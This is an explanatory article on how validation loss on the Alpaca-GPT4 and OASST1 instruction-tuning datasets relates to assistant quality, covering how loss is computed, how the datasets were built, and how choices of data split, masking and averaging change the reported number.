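# Loss on instruction-tuning datasets such as Alpaca-GPT4 and OASST1 as a measure of assistant quality

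## Instruction tuning, loss and answer quality: the basic terms

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant, using a dataset of requests paired with answers. Two widely used public datasets are Alpaca-GPT4, whose answers came from OpenAI's model GPT-4, and OASST1, whose conversations volunteers wrote. Developers hold back some of the pairs from training and measure how much probability the trained model gives to the answers in them, which they summarize as a single number called the validation loss. A lower loss means that the model fits those particular answers more closely, but not necessarily that it is a better assistant.

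### Tokens and base models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual way to build the list of allowed tokens, which starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent adjacent pair as a new token until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Given some text, the model estimates the probability that each token on the list comes next. These probabilities add up to 1, and in practice none of them is exactly zero.

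To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can also use the probabilities to score existing text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A base model might carry on by asking the same about Germany, because lists of questions are common on the web. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

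In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They found that people preferred the answers of their tuned model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights), to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3's size gave it an advantage at predicting general text, but it had not been trained to answer requests.

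### One answer through supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model further on example requests and answers, raising the probability of each answer. For example, a dataset might pair the request "Name a French city to visit" with the answer "I suggest Lyon", treated here as three tokens for simplicity. The dataset's answer is called a reference answer because it serves as the standard.

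The training program joins the request and the reference answer into one text, with special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and runs the model over it. At the start of the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program records the probability of "I", say 0.5. At the next position, the preceding text includes "I", and the model gives "suggest" a probability of 0.8. At the third position, it gives "Lyon" only 0.1, perhaps because it gives "Paris" most of the rest.

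The program feeds in the stored token at every step, even if the model rated another token higher. This is called teacher forcing (Vassar lecture slides, 2025). As the slides also show, the loss in general compares the correct probability distribution with the predicted one. Here the correct distribution assigns 1 to the actual next token and 0 to every other token, so the loss at each position reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

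| Token of the reference answer | Probability | Minus its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| suggest | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Lyon | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The loss is the average of the last column, (0.693 + 0.223 + 2.303) / 3, or about 1.07. The unit is the nat, which simply marks the use of natural logarithms. For a request x and a reference answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, *Express Your Doubts* (2025) writes the same quantity in general form:

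loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Real datasets hold thousands of answers of very different lengths, and developers have to decide which tokens count toward the loss and how to average the loss over them. Most leave out the tokens of the request.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order. In the example, perplexity is about 2.92, which means the model did as well on average as if it had spread its probability evenly over roughly three tokens at each step. The lowest possible loss is 0, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1, and a model reaches it only by giving every stored token a probability of 1.

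"Lyon" alone accounts for more than 70% of the three tokens' total loss. Because of the logarithm, a token with a low probability adds a large loss, whatever the model would have written instead. If "Paris" was the most likely token, the model would probably have given a good answer.

In each training step, the program uses calculus to find the direction of change for each weight in the model that lowers the loss fastest, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. This is gradient descent, which Serrano and colleagues compare to finding a valley in the dark by feeling for the steepest way down. If the step raises the probability of "Lyon" from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves the probabilities of the other two tokens unchanged, the loss falls from 1.07 to 0.84. Since the probabilities for the third token must add up to 1, the other candidates for that position lose a total of 0.1.

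Supervised fine-tuning can update all the model's parameters, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers in other fields, describes it. LoRA, a popular method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Both methods use the same loss formula. Lambert points out that the first training stage uses it too, so a base model becomes an assistant mostly through the change of data.

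### Training loss, validation loss and overfitting

Training programs usually adjust the weights after each group of examples, called a batch. One full pass over the training set is an epoch. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a large set of experiments to find good settings for this kind of training. In their main experiments, they trained each model on 5,000 examples for one epoch in batches of 8 to 64, which means about 78 to 625 adjustments. A run's recipe is the set of such choices, including the method, the number of epochs and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

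Training loss is the loss on the examples the model trained on. It is nearly useless as a measure of how well the model handles new requests, because a big enough model can memorise its training answers and push their perplexity close to 1. So developers set some examples aside before training, and the loss on these is the validation loss.

Training loss and validation loss usually both fall at first. If training goes on long enough, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off and then rises, because the model is learning details of the training answers that do not carry over to others. This is called overfitting. The textbook remedy is to stop where the validation loss is lowest, which is sound for predicting the answers in a dataset but less obviously so for improving the answers the model writes.

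*ScienceIDE* (2026), a project that trains models to work with scientific software, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B on demonstrations by a stronger one. Its validation loss fell from 0.383 nats per token after the first epoch to 0.340 after the third, so perplexity fell from about 1.47 to 1.40. There was no sign of overfitting at those two points. The validation examples came from 81 tasks that shared no identifiers with the 564 training tasks, but nobody independently checked whether related variants of a task appeared in both sets. If some did, the validation loss would be misleadingly low.

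### Scoring a stored answer and scoring a written one

There are two ways to test an assistant on the same request. One is to measure the probability it gives to the reference answer, as above. The other is to let it write its own answer and have a person or a program grade it.

The two methods can disagree completely on the request about French cities. Suppose the model's most likely answer is "I suggest Paris". A grader would accept this, but the loss is high on the third token, where the stored answer differs. Conversely, a model may give decent probabilities to most of the stored tokens, then go wrong when it has to continue from its own words instead of the reference answer.

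*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two procedures on multiple-choice tests, where the right answer is not in dispute. In the first, the program appended each candidate answer to the question and took the one with the highest probability as the model's choice. In the second, the model wrote out its answer. Models did much worse under the first procedure on every multiple-choice test in the study. Part of the gap may come from reasoning, because some of the written formats let the model work through the problem before answering, which the first procedure did not allow. Multiple-choice tests also differ greatly from open-ended requests, but the result shows that the probability of a given answer can badly understate what a model can do when it writes.

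Three methods of grading written answers are in common use. The most direct is human preference, in which people read two or more answers to a request and mark the one they like best. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for this and other labelling work, and reported that the contractors preferred the largest tuned model's answers to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This percentage is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats that of a fixed opponent.

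Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also use them to train a reward model, which can score any answer. In the standard version that Lambert describes, the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. A difference of 1 point corresponds to about 73%. Reward models are also used to train assistants. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations written by their contractors, then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings, and finally used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to make the assistant's answers score higher.

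The third kind of grader is a judge model, a language model used to grade answers or to choose the better of two. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to grade each answer from 1 to 10 for correctness, clarity and how well it followed the instructions. The researchers withheld the dataset's own answer from the judge and told it to "allow semantically correct answers with different wording", which the loss does not do.

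Judged quality is how good a model's own answers are, as rated by people, a reward model or a judge model. All three kinds of rating are imperfect measures of helpfulness, and judge models have known biases, but they are based on what the assistant would say to a user.

### Why anyone would want the loss to work

The first attraction of loss is that it takes less computation than grading written answers. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* had the judge grade 100 answers at each of twelve points in a training run, which required 1,200 written answers and 1,200 gradings. The model has to run one step for every token it writes, and the judge then has to read the answer. Computing the loss on the same 100 examples takes a single pass over text that already exists. Loss also needs no human labour, as Serrano and colleagues note, and training can minimise it directly, unlike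 a contractor's rating.

Loss is also more precise than a pass rate. If a judge passes or fails 200 answers, the score moves in steps of half a percentage point, and only when an answer changes between pass and fail. The loss can change whenever the probability of any stored token changes. O'Neill and colleagues could therefore report that halving the size of a LoRA add-on raised the validation loss by between 0.0009 and 0.0028 nats. An increase of 0.003 nats lowers the typical probability of a stored token by about 0.3% of its value, which a user would be unlikely to notice. The researchers did not grade any written answers in that comparison, so the figures show only which setting fits the stored answers better.

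Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this advantage across 30 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between different models (the signal) by the random variation in one model's score near the end of its training (the noise). They did this with both the usual score, such as the share of questions right, and the negative log-probability of the correct answer per byte of text, which is the loss in another unit. Using this loss instead of the usual score raised the ratio from 10.0 to 31.5 for the average over all 30 benchmarks, and from 2.0 to 41.8 for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Small models fail nearly all such problems, so the share they solve barely helps show which of them is closer to success, while the probability they give to a correct program keeps rising.

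This is good evidence that loss can distinguish between similar models, but weaker evidence that it ranks them correctly. The ratio is high for any steady score that varies widely between models, whatever the score measures. The study also used base models and tests that mostly have a correct answer, while a request for travel advice does not.

O'Neill and colleagues tested when a lower loss means a more helpful assistant, using 200 held-out examples per task. They computed the loss on the stored answer, then had the model write its own answer for a judge to assess. Lower loss generally accompanied higher judged quality when they varied only the learning rate and batch size and kept the model, dataset and training method fixed. This relationship did not always hold between two families of untuned base models. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but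 wrote worse answers. The positive result also came from a favourable setting, because the researchers had built their datasets by revising each reference answer until it passed the task's own evaluation, which was not done for Alpaca-GPT4 or OASST1.

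## How Alpaca-GPT4 and OASST1 were made and what their answers contain

Alpaca-GPT4 and OASST1 both appeared in April 2023. GPT-4 wrote the answers in Alpaca-GPT4, responding to instructions that an older model had generated. Volunteers wrote the replies in OASST1 and also rated and ranked one another's work.

### The Alpaca instructions

The instructions in Alpaca-GPT4 come from Alpaca, an earlier dataset that a Stanford University group released in March 2023. The group wanted to train an assistant on an academic budget. As Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Alpaca*, they adapted Self-Instruct, a method in which an existing language model generates the training data. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. A program put examples from this set into a prompt and used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family, to generate more.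 This gave them about 52,000 different instructions, each with an answer, for less than $500.

According to Stanford's notes on the code, the program kept the price down by requesting 20 instructions at a time and making one example per instruction, instead of the two or three made in Self-Instruct. The group also reported a slight error in the prompt and asked later users to correct it.

About 40% of the entries have both an instruction and an input, which is the text or list the instruction applies to. *KaSA* (2024), a paper on a fine-tuning method, reprints one with the instruction "Create a classification task by clustering the given list of items" and the input "Apples, oranges, bananas, strawberries, pineapples". The request is odd because clustering a list and creating a classification task are different jobs. It also has many acceptable answers, since one can group fruit by colour,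 climate or botanical family.

### One GPT-4 answer per instruction

In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) kept Alpaca's instructions and replaced its answers with GPT-4's, generating one answer per instruction. They also made a Chinese version by having ChatGPT translate the instructions and GPT-4 answer them in Chinese, but the name Alpaca-GPT4 usually refers to the English one.

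*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) reports an average length of 161.8 for GPT-4's answers and 64.6 for text-davinci-003's, apparently in tokens.

For example, a short answer to the fruit request might read "Citrus: oranges. Berries: strawberries. Tropical: bananas, pineapples. Other: apples." A longer one might begin "Here is one way to group these fruits", give the same four groups as a formatted list with a reason for each, and finish by offering other groupings. The content is nearly the same, but a model that usually answers in the short style will give a low probability to the opening words of the long one.

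Peng and colleagues found a related problem when they tested models on a different dataset, Unnatural Instructions, using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its wording an answer shares, in the same order, with a stored answer. On average, the Alpaca model scored higher than GPT-4. When the stored answer was very short, GPT-4 often gave the right answer with extra words around it, which the researchers thought had probably lowered its score. ROUGE-L is calculated from written answers and the loss from probabilities, but both depend on the wording of a stored text.

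Two of the settings Peng and colleagues used to call GPT-4 also affect the loss. The first is the temperature, which they set to 1.0, with no restriction on which tokens could be sampled. GPT-4 therefore picked each token at random in proportion to its own probabilities, and a second run would usually have produced different wording. GPT-4's own loss on these answers, if it could be computed, would be well above 0, because it would equal the average randomness of GPT-4's choices. No other model could be expected to have a lower loss on answers it had not seen.

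The second setting capped each answer at 512 tokens, so longer answers are cut off there, possibly in mid-sentence. Many training programs, including the one Wang and colleagues used, add an end marker after each stored answer. When an answer is cut off, the model has to predict that marker at a point where a sensible writer would not stop.

Peng and colleagues also compared the most common verb-and-noun pairs in the two sets of answers and found fewer rare pairs in GPT-4's. They suggested that this was because the Alpaca process filtered out near-duplicate instructions and theirs did not. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 answered the same filtered instructions. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4 phrased its answers more uniformly.

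### OASST1's volunteers and their trees

OASST1 is the first dataset from OpenAssistant, an open-source project in which more than 13,500 volunteers worked through a website. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) describes how the site divided each conversation into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt. So many people enjoyed writing prompts that a lottery decided which ones would continue. Other volunteers checked the prompt for spam and rated its quality, and then volunteers playing the assistant wrote replies. Others played the user and wrote follow-up messages. Successive assistant replies in one conversation can therefore come from different people.

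Most messages could receive more than one reply, so a conversation grew into a tree with the opening prompt at its root. Volunteers then ranked the assistant replies to each message. The project merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs, which compares replies two at a time. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer both A and B to C, and two prefer A to B. The method accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted, which gives the order A, B, C.

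The OASST1 organisers asked volunteers to write as a polite, friendly assistant, check facts against credible sources and keep replies concise. When asked for an opinion, volunteers were to present at least two common viewpoints, and they had to include a warning with advice on subjects such as medicine or law. But the website encouraged longer messages with a progress bar under the reply box, and it awarded extra points for replies that others ranked highly. Wang and colleagues measured an average reply length of 212.5, longer than GPT-4's answers.

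The complete release has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. It contains 66,497 trees, but 52,159 of them consist of a single prompt that was still waiting in the lottery. Most users want the finished trees, and OpenAssistant's dataset page offers a file of 10,364 of these, with spam and deleted messages removed. The project split the 88,838 messages in these trees into 84,437 for training and 4,401 for validation.

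The OASST1 release includes 8,576 messages labelled as synthetic, meaning that a machine wrote them. One is the sample message on OpenAssistant's page, the opening of a story written by one of the project's own early models. If all 8,576 were assistant replies, they would make up about 12% of the 69,614 assistant replies in the release. The label makes these messages easy to remove, but replies that volunteers secretly pasted from ChatGPT are harder to find. The organisers banned people they caught doing this and deleted messages with telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that some pasted text probably got through.

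### Turning a tree into training examples

A language model trains on sequences of text, so a program has to cut each tree into conversations. OpenAssistant calls any path from the root down to a message a thread. Its page shows part of a tree that starts with the question "Why can't we divide by 0?" Two assistant replies follow. A user responds to the second reply with a remark about irrational numbers, and the assistant answers that too. Three of the threads in this fragment end in an assistant reply:

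1. the question and the first reply
2. the question and the second reply
3. the question, the second reply, the remark and the answer to it

According to OpenAssistant's *oasst data* notes, the project's fine-tuning code loads all threads that end in an assistant reply. In the fragment above, the second reply occurs in two such threads. If a program scores every assistant message in every thread, that reply counts twice toward the loss. If the program also splits threads at random between training and validation, instead of keeping each tree together, the same reply can end up in both sets.

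Other programs process the trees differently. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* starts from the file of all 66,497 trees, adds a system prompt (a general instruction to the assistant) to each conversation and drops those with two messages or fewer, counting the system prompt. It then makes its own split, by default putting 95% of the data in the training set. Two teams that each report a validation loss "on OASST1" may therefore have measured it on different text.

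Many developers keep only the best-ranked replies. Kilcher and colleagues trained one of their models only on top-ranked threads. They trained another on a newer export of the data, limited to 20 languages, with a setting that apparently kept the two best replies to each message. This left 29,899 examples. Wang and colleagues did not restrict the data in this way and had 34,795 examples.

The choice between the full set and a top-ranked subset also affects how low the loss can go. In the full set, the same prompt can have two different reference answers. If they begin with different tokens, a model cannot give both a probability of 1. Its average loss at that position is lowest when it gives each a probability of 0.5, and that loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A top-ranked subset keeps only one of the two answers, which removes this conflict from the data, but a model scored on a new prompt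 still has to predict which of many good answers the volunteers preferred.

Selection also makes the answers more alike. The organisers told volunteers to mark replies down for missing warnings and poor formatting, so a low loss on top-ranked answers depends more on predicting warnings and tidy lists. A top rank only means that volunteers ranked a reply above the alternatives. The synthetic story on OpenAssistant's page has the highest rank, but the three people who rated its quality gave it an average of 0.416, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

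### How the answers compare

| | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | OASST1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the requests | text-davinci-003, from 175 human examples | Alpaca | Volunteers |
| Source of the answers | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Mostly volunteers |
| Examples, as counted by Wang and colleagues | 52,002 | 52,002 | 34,795 |
| Average turns per conversation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Average answer length | 64.6 | 161.8 | 212.5 |
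| Languages | English | English, with a separate Chinese version | 35 |
| Terms of use | Non-commercial (CC BY-NC 4.0) | Research and non-commercial | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |

OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of the two Alpaca datasets. When Alpaca was released, the terms prohibited using the output of OpenAI's models to develop competing models, as Taori and colleagues noted. According to the project page for *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, use of its data is also subject to OpenAI's terms.

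OASST1 covers 35 languages, but about 45% of its messages are in English and 27% in Spanish. The Spanish share is high partly because well-known members of the Spanish machine-learning community publicised the project. Only 19 messages are in Slovak. A loss averaged over the whole dataset therefore mostly measures how well a model predicts English and Spanish text, and is almost no evidence of how well it handles Slovak.

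The volunteers were also unrepresentative of the public. Kilcher and colleagues surveyed 270 of them and reported that 89.1% were men and that the median age was 26. They recruited respondents on the project's Discord chat server, so the figures describe the most active members better than they describe all 13,500 volunteers. Those members may matter most, however, because a small number of contributors wrote a large part of the dataset.

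### Errors and refusals

In the largest audit of the Alpaca answers, Chen, Li and colleagues (*AlpaGasus*, 2023) asked ChatGPT to grade each answer for accuracy from 0 to 5. Only 9,229 of the 52,002 answers, about 18%, scored 4.5 or more. When they graded Alpaca-GPT4 the same way, 13,721 answers, about 26%, reached that score.

The three quarters of GPT-4's answers that fell below the threshold were not necessarily wrong. ChatGPT graded in half-point steps, and of the roughly 39,000 Alpaca answers that scored at least 4, about 30,000 missed the threshold by half a point. Only 2,996 of the roughly 15,000 answers in Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks, passed the same test. ChatGPT was also weaker than GPT-4, whose mistakes it was supposed to find. The audit is reasonable evidence that GPT-4's answers were better than text-davinci-003's, but it does not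 provide an error rate for either.

People have also corrected the data by hand. One corrected version, Alpaca-Cleaned, has 51,760 examples and, according to *FANNO* (2024), fixes problems such as made-up facts and instructions that had run together. *FANNO* calls it a cleaned Alpaca-GPT4, while Chen and colleagues call it a cleaned Alpaca. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) lists many studies that trained on only 1,000 examples from a larger dataset, including Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4. One such sample consists of Alpaca's 1,000 longest entries, which are far from typical. To interpret a reported loss, a reader needs to know which version of the dataset was used and which examples were selected from it.

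Quality control for OASST1 depended on the volunteers. The organisers told them to put accuracy and helpfulness first, and to rank a reply that admitted ignorance above a wrong answer but below a correct one. Moderators could delete bad messages, which also removed everything below them in the tree. Users can filter the remaining messages by quality rating, but each message was rated by only a few volunteers, who can agree on a wrong answer.

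Neither Peng and colleagues nor Kilcher and colleagues counted refusals. Alpaca-GPT4's refusals reflect what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to decline by early 2023. OpenAssistant's organisers asked volunteers to refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content, but preferred useful warnings to blanket refusals. They also asked prompt writers to avoid requests that an assistant could only refuse, so outright refusals are probably uncommon in OASST1. When the dataset's answer is a refusal, a model that would have helped gets a high loss, whether or not helping was right.

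### What a model has to imitate

To get a low loss on Alpaca-GPT4, a model has to predict how GPT-4 answered in early 2023, including its usual openings, its formatting and its mistakes. If GPT-4 got a date wrong, a model that gives the right date a high probability gets a higher loss. Better knowledge still lowers the loss wherever GPT-4 was right, and a model that cannot follow the request will predict the answer badly. The loss therefore partly reflects ability, but it doesn't separate ability from a match in style.

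Many people wrote the replies in OASST1. A model may be able to predict a reply's language and rough level of formality from the earlier messages, but not whether its writer tends to write two sentences or a page with headings. GPT-4's answers in Alpaca-GPT4 are probably easier to predict, since one model produced them all in response to the same prompt format. A higher loss on OASST1 than on Alpaca-GPT4 is therefore no evidence that a model is worse at conversation, and each loss should be compared only with other results on the same dataset.

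Unlike Alpaca-GPT4, OASST1 tests some replies that depend on earlier turns. Its conversations average 1.6 turns, though, so long exchanges make up little of the dataset.

### Old facts and public files

The OASST1 release contains data only up to April 12, 2023, and answers in both datasets have become outdated. For example, a stored answer might name Tokyo as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, which was correct in early 2023. A newer model trained on text about the 2024 Paris games will give "Tokyo" a low probability, so its more current information raises its loss on that answer.

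Expectations of assistants have changed too. The OpenAssistant organisers told volunteers not to supply information that the assistant could not access, such as the current weather. Many assistants can now look up the weather, so it would be wrong for them to reply that they can't, even though that reply was honest in 2023.

Newer models may also have seen the answers before. Stanford put the Alpaca data on GitHub as a single file in March 2023. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) drew attention to the project that same month. OASST1 has been free to download since April 2023. Developers train base models on huge collections of web pages and code, which could easily include these files or copies of them. A base model that had memorised some of the answers would get a lower loss on them without being a better assistant.

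The original LLaMA, the base model for Alpaca, can't have been trained on the Alpaca data because Meta released it before the data existed. Later base models could plausibly have been trained on the files, but there is no direct evidence that any particular one was. One test would be to write new answers of similar style and difficulty and compare the losses on these with the losses on the published answers. If one base model did unusually well on the published answers and other models did not, memorisation would be a likely explanation. The risk is greatest when comparing different base models, since one may have seen the data and the other not. Two fine-tuning runs from the same base model at least share the same exposure.

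Some fine-tuned models are documented as having been trained on these datasets. Wang and colleagues trained their Tülu models on a mixture that included both Alpaca-GPT4 and OASST1. A Tülu model's loss on any example from that mixture is therefore training loss.

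## How the loss is computed and which choices change it

To compute a validation loss, a program holds out some examples, formats them for the model, splits them into tokens, picks out the tokens of the reference answers and averages their negative log-probabilities. Each step involves a choice, and few choices have an agreed default. Two teams can therefore score the same model on the same dataset and get losses that differ by more than the improvements they want to measure.

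### Holding out examples

In *IAPT*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested a lightweight fine-tuning method on cleaned Alpaca and set aside 1,000 of its examples for validation. They measured the loss on these examples every 200 training steps, stopped after ten checks without improvement, and kept the version of the model with the lowest loss. The lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be a little too low, so a team that picks its model this way needs separate examples, not used for training or selection, to report an unbiased loss.

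If the losses of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.016 nats. That is several times the 0.003 nats that separated some of the LoRA settings described earlier. Scoring two models on the same 1,000 answers makes the comparison much more precise, because an answer that is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026), a paper on saving memory during training, held out 2% of the data with the random seed fixed at 42, so anyone who runs the same code on the same file gets the same split.

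A random split is fair only if the held-out examples are new to the model. Alpaca's filter for near-duplicates compared only the instructions, so two differently worded questions about the capital of Spain could both pass it. If one goes into the training set and the other into the validation set, the model can lower its validation loss by repeating a memorised answer.

Datasets with different names can also overlap. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) note in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* that the maintainers of cleaned Alpaca had recently combined it with data from Alpaca-GPT4. Answers in cleaned Alpaca averaged 163 tokens, almost exactly the average for Alpaca-GPT4, so GPT-4 probably wrote most of them. If a model is trained on Alpaca-GPT4, its loss on cleaned Alpaca would therefore cover many answers from its training data.

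A training/validation split of OASST1 should keep each conversation tree in one set, because threads from the same tree can share replies. If the split is by thread, and each of a tree's three threads independently has a 95% chance of going to the training set, a thread in the validation set has a 99.75% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. Splitting by message has the same fault, because it can separate two answers to one question that give the same facts in similar words. Either method makes the validation loss too low, and the error grows with the number of epochs, as the model memorises more of its training set.

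### From text to scored tokens

The program next puts each example into a chat template, which adds the turn markers and sometimes a system prompt. Zhu and colleagues used a template that described the model as "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" before every request.

The scoring template should match the one used in training. If the scoring program omits the system prompt or uses another model's markers, the input is unfamiliar to the model, which will usually give the reference answer a lower probability. This complicates comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The markers may have been rare in the base model's training data, so part of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from learning the format.

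A tokeniser then turns the formatted text into a list of tokens. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a paper on teaching models safe behaviour, describes a common way to separate the request from the answer. The program formats the conversation up to the start of the assistant's turn, tokenises that part alone and counts its tokens. It then copies the full token list to use as the prediction targets and replaces that many tokens at the start of the copy with −100, which the loss function ignores. The model still reads the request, but its predictions of the request do not count towards the loss.

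Hugging Face's *Transformers* is the most widely used library for this work. According to its documentation, the loss function shifts the labels (the correct tokens) by one position, so that the prediction made at each token is compared with the next token. The model therefore predicts the first token of the answer at the last token of the template text that opens the assistant's turn.

In a conversation with several turns, the program can score every assistant reply or only the last. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* scored only the last. The choice makes no difference for Alpaca-GPT4, where every conversation has one turn. In OASST1, it changes how many first replies and follow-ups enter the average.

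Programs also differ on whether they include the end-of-answer marker in the loss. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) includes it, with good reason, because a model that cannot predict where to stop will ramble. But the marker is often easy to predict, so including it can lower the average loss, especially for short answers. If the marker has a loss of 0.1 nats, it lowers the average for a 10-token answer from 2.0 to 1.83 but leaves the average for a 190-token answer at 0.50.

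### The formula with its mask

The mask is a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each token that counts and a 0 for each token that does not. With m for the mask, i for the example and t for the position within it, the loss is:

loss = − [ Σᵢ Σₜ m(i,t) × log p(token t of example i | all earlier tokens of example i) ] / [ Σᵢ Σₜ m(i,t) ]

The numerator sums the log-probabilities of the scored tokens, and the denominator counts those tokens. When the mask covers exactly the answers, this is the formula that *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) gives for conventional instruction tuning.

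Some programs also score the request. *SPECTRUM* (2026), a paper on training models on their own output, explicitly states that its training loss includes it. Suppose a request has 20 tokens at 3.0 nats each, because requests are hard to predict, and the answer has 160 tokens at 1.0. Scoring only the answer gives an average of 1.0, and scoring both gives 1.22. If the program also scores 40 tokens of fixed template text, which a tuned model predicts almost perfectly, the average falls to about 1.0, matching the answer-only figure by coincidence.

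When requests are long and answers are short, a loss that counts both can mostly measure how well the model predicts the requests. A note on the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka's website, *when mask prompt tokens*, also warns that fixed template text can outweigh short answers. It recommends masking, which leaves the prompt tokens out of the loss, partly because the result is easier to interpret.

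Two losses should be computed with the same mask before they are compared, but a shared mask does not always make them comparable. *MathShikkha* (2026) trained small models on maths problems in Bangla, either with the final answer alone or with the reasoning before it, and masked the request in both cases so that masking could not explain any difference. The two losses would still not be comparable, because the first is an average over the few tokens of the final answer and the second is mostly an average over explanatory prose.

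### Averaging answers of different lengths

The formula above gives every token the same weight, so a long answer counts for more than a short one. The alternative is to average the loss over the tokens in each answer, then average those results over the answers. If a 10-token answer has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and a 190-token answer has a loss of 0.5, their totals are 20 and 95 nats. Averaging by token gives 115 / 200, or 0.575, while averaging by answer gives (2.0 + 0.5) / 2, or 1.25.

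The choice can also change which model looks better. Suppose model A has the losses just given and model B has a loss of 1.0 on the short answer and 0.6 on the long one.

| Method of averaging | Model A | Model B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By token | 0.575 | 0.62 | A |
| By the square root of answer length | 0.78 | 0.67 | B |
| By answer | 1.25 | 0.80 | B |

The square-root method comes from *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model that handles text and images. The model's developers averaged by token when training on shorter texts. For texts of up to 256,000 tokens, they weighted each example by the square root of its number of scored tokens so that a few very long examples would not dominate. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging first by token and then by conversation during training, also to limit the influence of long outputs. A drop in training loss at the moment of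 such a switch would not show whether the model had improved.

Which average to use for a validation loss depends on what it is meant to measure. Averaging by token measures how well the model predicts the text as a whole. Averaging by answer gives each request equal weight, which is closer to how a judge model scores an assistant, but it makes the result depend heavily on very short answers. If a stored answer is the single word "Yes" and the model assigned most of the probability to "Correct", the loss on that one token counts as much as the average loss over an entire essay.

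### Averages that depend on the batch size

Some programs produce a third kind of average by accident, because they average by token within each batch and then weight every batch equally. With the two answers above, model A's loss is 0.575 if both are in one batch and 1.25 if each has its own.

In a Hugging Face forum post titled *Evaluation loss changes with batch size*, a user scored Qwen2.5-3B on the same 512 samples of general text, changing only the batch size. The loss was 2.414 with one text per batch and 2.296 with 16. This difference of 0.118 nats, which lowers perplexity from about 11.2 to 9.9, has nothing to do with the model. The user fixed the problem by averaging over texts. Adding up all the losses and all the token counts, then dividing once at the end, also gives the same result for every batch size.

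The same fault affects training. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open assistants, describes how it made the weight of each token in Hugging Face's library depend on how the examples were grouped. The Tulu developers switched to summing the losses without dividing, and retuned the learning rate. Hugging Face's documentation now describes dividing by the number of scored tokens across all the batches in a training step, though a custom loss function must accept that number as an input.

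Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that two other widely used training programs, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, still had the fault in April 2026. They trace it to code written for base models. That code packs text into sequences of equal length, so every batch has the same number of tokens and the error cancels out. In fine-tuning, answers vary in length, so the error affects almost every step.

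When Limozin and colleagues fixed the averaging in OpenRLHF, the model's average score on six tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 48.3 to 49.1. Repeated runs vary by about that much, so the fix may have had little effect on the model. It also made the reported training loss much steadier but did not shift its average. This is consistent with the forum user's larger shift if the short texts in that user's sample were harder to predict per token than the long ones, because the grouping changes the average only when length and loss are related.

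### The same answer in different tokens

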